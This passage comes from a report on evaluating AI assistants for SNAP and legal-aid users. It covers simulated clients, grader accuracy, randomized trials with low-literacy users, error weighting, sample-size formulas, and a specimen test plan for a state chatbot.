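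CitizenQuery-UK, the British test of government questions, seems well suited to comparing groups because Majithia and colleagues gave every question an invented asker with one of five levels of education and one of three levels of digital literacy. But they report results only by model. An earlier version, described by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues in *OpenGovCorpus*, used a grader that took the asker into account and found answers that didn't suit the person asking.

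Anyone could split the public CitizenQuery-UK data by education, but the result would be hard to interpret because different askers have different questions. If the less educated askers had more questions about disability benefits, a gap between education groups could be due to the subject rather than the askers' education.

### Simulated clients

In Public Benefits Bench, the SNAP test, GPT-5.5 plays the client in a conversation with the assistant being tested. It asks the opening question and answers follow-ups from a set of notes. Vals AI chose GPT-5.5 for this role because it kept to its instructions 99.89% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades the conversation against the experts' criteria.

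A simulated client can follow its instructions almost perfectly and still behave nothing like a confused person. In the published Missouri conversation, the client sends its follow-up questions as a bulleted list, gives the dates of two deposits, and ends with a summary of the rules of more than 200 words. Ray probably wouldn't do any of this.

The notes for that conversation also list what a good answer should cover, including Missouri's actual rule, so the client could steer the assistant toward the right answer. If the notes for other questions are similar, hints from the client may account for some of the 24 points that models gained from conversation.

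Other research suggests that simulated users make assistants look better than they are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 AI models play customers with the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite about three times as often. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

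A simulated user can also hide differences between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a shopping assistant with real people in the United States. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Changing the model that played the user moved the assistant's success rate by up to nine points, almost as much as the 11-point gap between dialects. The assistant was GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

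Developers can make simulated clients more difficult. *VeriSim* (2026) adds communication problems to simulated patients, which lowered the accuracy of two medical models from about 79% to 63%. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) checks whether a simulated patient gives away information before the model asks a useful question. A simulated SNAP client could write short messages and mention a second job only if the assistant asks about other income.

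Simulated users are hard to make realistic through instructions alone. When Zhou and colleagues told a model to behave more like the people in their study, some habits improved, but its score for overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the conclusions hold.

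### Checking the grader

Vals AI checked its grader by having SNAP experts mark the same 124 criteria, taken from 20 answers. The grader agreed with the experts on 100 of them, or 80.6%. The three other models that Vals AI considered agreed on 98 or 99, so the choice between them hardly mattered. The published breakdown covers 122 criteria:

| | Grader passed | Grader failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts passed | 67 | 15 |
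| Experts failed | 7 | 33 |

The grader was stricter than the experts, passing only 67 of the 82 criteria they passed, or 82%. If it is equally strict with every model, even an answer that satisfied the experts on every point would score about 82%. Some of the 23% that the best model missed may therefore be the grader's mistakes. But 20 answers from one model are far too few to correct the published scores.

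An inaccurate grader also makes gaps between groups look smaller. This one passes about 82% of good points and 17.5% of bad ones, so a true gap shrinks to about 64% of its size (0.817 − 0.175 = 0.642). If Ray's answers were five points worse than Dana's, the test would show a gap of about three points. This assumes the grader makes the same mistakes with both, but it could give answers higher marks for being longer and more formal, as the answers fluent writers receive tend to be. Experts should therefore check its marks separately for each group.

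### Trials with real users

The medical trial described earlier is a good template for a trial with SNAP recipients or tenants. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked people to choose one of five next steps in each scenario, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose the right step 56% of the time on average, while the people using them did so less than 45% of the time.

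Other tests didn't predict how people did. Bean and colleagues replaced the people with simulated patients, who chose the right step 57% of the time. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients was only loosely related to how hard it was for people.

Saved conversations can show what went wrong. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

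In a SNAP trial, participants could get an invented letter about a missed interview. Half would use the assistant, and the other half would use whatever help they normally have. Researchers would then ask each person what they would do next and by what date.

Researchers have also run randomized trials with real court cases. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people without lawyers in US federal courts, cites one from Massachusetts that James Greiner and colleagues published in 2013. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those offered only limited help. A legal aid group that has to turn people away could likewise assign access to an assistant by lottery.

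JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews, and Gosciak and colleagues are testing whether quoting the exact rule helps caseworkers use a chatbot more accurately.

### Case outcomes after launch

Public records can show changes that no trial of an assistant would catch. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) looks at civil cases in 89 US federal court districts. The share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, but was about 17% by 2025. The study compares this trend with petitions from prisoners, who usually have little access to AI.

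The rise in filings suggests that AI is bringing more people to court without lawyers. But the number of filings doesn't show who used AI or whether they won, and something other than AI could have affected prisoners and other litigants differently.

A state agency could learn more about its own SNAP assistant by launching it first in randomly chosen counties. If procedural denials fell there and not elsewhere, the assistant would be the likely cause. The agency probably knows each household's preferred language but not how well its members read, so it would need to survey some households to compare results by literacy level.

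Total enrollment would be a poor measure of success, because a good assistant correctly tells some people that they don't qualify. Gosciak and colleagues add that many other things affect enrollment between a conversation and a decision. Agency records also leave out people like Elena, who never applied.

### Measures beyond average accuracy

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Gap between groups | Accuracy for fluent writers minus accuracy for people with low literacy |
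| Severity-weighted error | Total cost of the wrong answers, divided by the number of questions |
| Correct abstention | Share of unanswerable questions the assistant declines, and share of answerable ones it answers |
| Correct escalation | Share of risky cases it passes to a person, and share of routine ones it handles itself |
| Right next step | Share of users who end up doing what an expert would advise |

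A developer could close the gap between groups by making answers worse for everyone, so a test should also report each group's accuracy.

Weighting mistakes by severity can change which assistant looks better. Suppose a minor mistake costs $10 and a serious one costs $600. Over 100 questions, one assistant makes 15 minor mistakes and five serious ones, while another makes 24 minor mistakes and one serious one. The first is more accurate (80% compared with 75%), but its mistakes cost an average of $31.50 per question, against $8.40 for the second.

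Very serious mistakes need a separate test because they may be too rare to show up in an ordinary one. If an assistant makes no such mistake in 3,000 independent trials, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even that rate could be too high for a question like Amina's about which citizenship box to tick.

Abstention and escalation each need two figures, one for cases that call for it and one for cases that don't, because an assistant that declined every question would score 100% on the unanswerable ones. Many tests don't measure abstention. Lou and Shin gave credit only for correct answers in their experiment with law questions, so declining counted the same as a wrong answer.

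Measuring user satisfaction is no substitute for checking whether the assistant gave the right next step. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check. They may often have been right, because the check was crude. But a SNAP applicant can also be pleased with an answer that makes her miss out on the benefit. A test should separately count the people the assistant wrongly discouraged from applying and those it wrongly encouraged, since wrongly discouraging someone usually does more harm. Bean and colleagues similarly reported whether people overestimated or underestimated how serious a condition was.

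### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an assistant gets 70% of fluent writers' questions right and 65% of low-literacy users' questions right. A small test could easily miss this gap by chance. If the two groups ask different questions, the number of answers needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Here the result is

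n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

The test therefore needs about 1,370 answers per group. For a gap between 70% and 60%, it would need only about 350.

Using the same questions for both groups reduces the number, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some questions are hard however the user words them, and comparing two versions of the same question removes that source of noise. Suppose these are the results for the original and low-literacy versions:

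| | Low-literacy version right | Low-literacy version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 61% | 9% |
| Original wrong | 4% | 26% |

Accuracy is still 70% and 65%, but only the 13% of questions with different results say anything about the gap. The number of questions needed is

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.04 − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 400

Each question needs two answers, so this test takes 800 answers instead of 2,740. If the true gap were only one point and results still differed on 13% of the questions, the test would need about 10,000 questions.

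Grading several criteria per answer doesn't help as much as it seems to. Suppose a test has 200 answers with seven criteria each, or 1,400 in total. If the assistant uses the wrong state's rules, it may fail most of the seven at once, so they aren't seven independent pieces of evidence. With a correlation of 0.3 between criteria in the same answer, the effective number is

1,400 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.3) = 500

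Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error in one reading test. Rewrites of the same question are also related, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and its rewrites as a single unit. The free software described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) can calculate the margin of error this way and compare paired answers.

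### Recruiting and protecting participants

Online panels are a poor place to find people who struggle to read. Bean and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, the paid survey website that JUSTICE also used. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) used Prolific's records to recruit 96 people with different levels of education, but schooling is only a rough guide to literacy. Adult education classes, food banks and legal aid waiting rooms are better places to recruit. Researchers should then give each person a short reading test in private, testing English separately from their first language.

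Written attention checks, which many studies use to exclude careless participants, could exclude the people the trial is meant to study. About 37% of the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment failed a demanding attention check, and Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because distraction is part of the job.

People who have trouble reading may not understand a long consent form, so a researcher can explain the study aloud in the participant's language, then ask the person to describe it in their own words before agreeing. US federal research rules allow spoken consent with a witness and a short written form, and an ethics board can waive the signature in some low-risk studies. The researcher should tell the participant that refusing won't affect their benefits or their place in line for a lawyer.

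Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per person, while the 96 people in the education study got $3 for 10 to 15 minutes, or $12 to $18 an hour. Someone who reads slowly may need an hour, and may also need bus fare and childcare. Researchers should pay for that time even if the person stops early. A payment could count as income for SNAP, so researchers should check the state's rules and explain them to people before they agree to take part.

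Testing with invented cases is the safest way to prevent harm. Bean and colleagues used them for that reason, although they note that this leaves out the stress of a real emergency. At the end of the test, someone should tell each participant the right answer aloud, since those who used a faulty assistant might otherwise apply its advice to their own cases. If a later trial uses real cases, a lawyer or caseworker should check the advice before participants act on it. Researchers should avoid recording anyone's immigration status unless the study depends on it.

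### A specimen plan for a SNAP assistant

Suppose a state agency wants to test a new SNAP chatbot. The numbers below are a starting point, based partly on the calculations above.

1. SNAP experts write 500 questions with correct answers and estimate what a mistake on each would cost. Each question has a fluent version, a low-literacy version and a limited-English version, and people from those groups help with the wording. Under the assumptions above, 500 questions are enough to detect a five-point gap for either group, even with a stricter threshold to allow for making two comparisons.
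2. Two different AI models play clients in 200 conversations and reveal each fact only when the chatbot asks for it. In 50 of the conversations, the chatbot should hand over to a person, and in another 50 it can't find the answer and should say so. Experts grade a random 50 to check the AI grader.
3. Thirty people with low literacy repeat some of the simulated conversations. If the chatbot does much worse with them, the agency makes the simulated clients more realistic and repeats step 2.
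4. The agency recruits 400 people with low literacy and randomly assigns them to the chatbot or their usual help. Allowing for dropouts, this is enough to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who choose the right next step. Finding out whether the chatbot helps them as much as it helps fluent readers would take roughly four times as many people.
5. The agency launches the chatbot in randomly chosen counties and compares procedural denials there and elsewhere for at least a year, so that most households come up for renewal. It also phones a random sample of users, in their own language, to ask what they did.
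6. The agency repeats steps 1 and 2 whenever the model or the SNAP rules change, after updating the expected answers.

Before testing the chatbot, the agency should write down which results would stop the launch. For example, it should not launch if people with low literacy choose the right step less often with the chatbot than without it, or if even one answer leads a noncitizen to claim citizenship. The agency should also name someone who can switch the chatbot off, to avoid a delay like New York City's.
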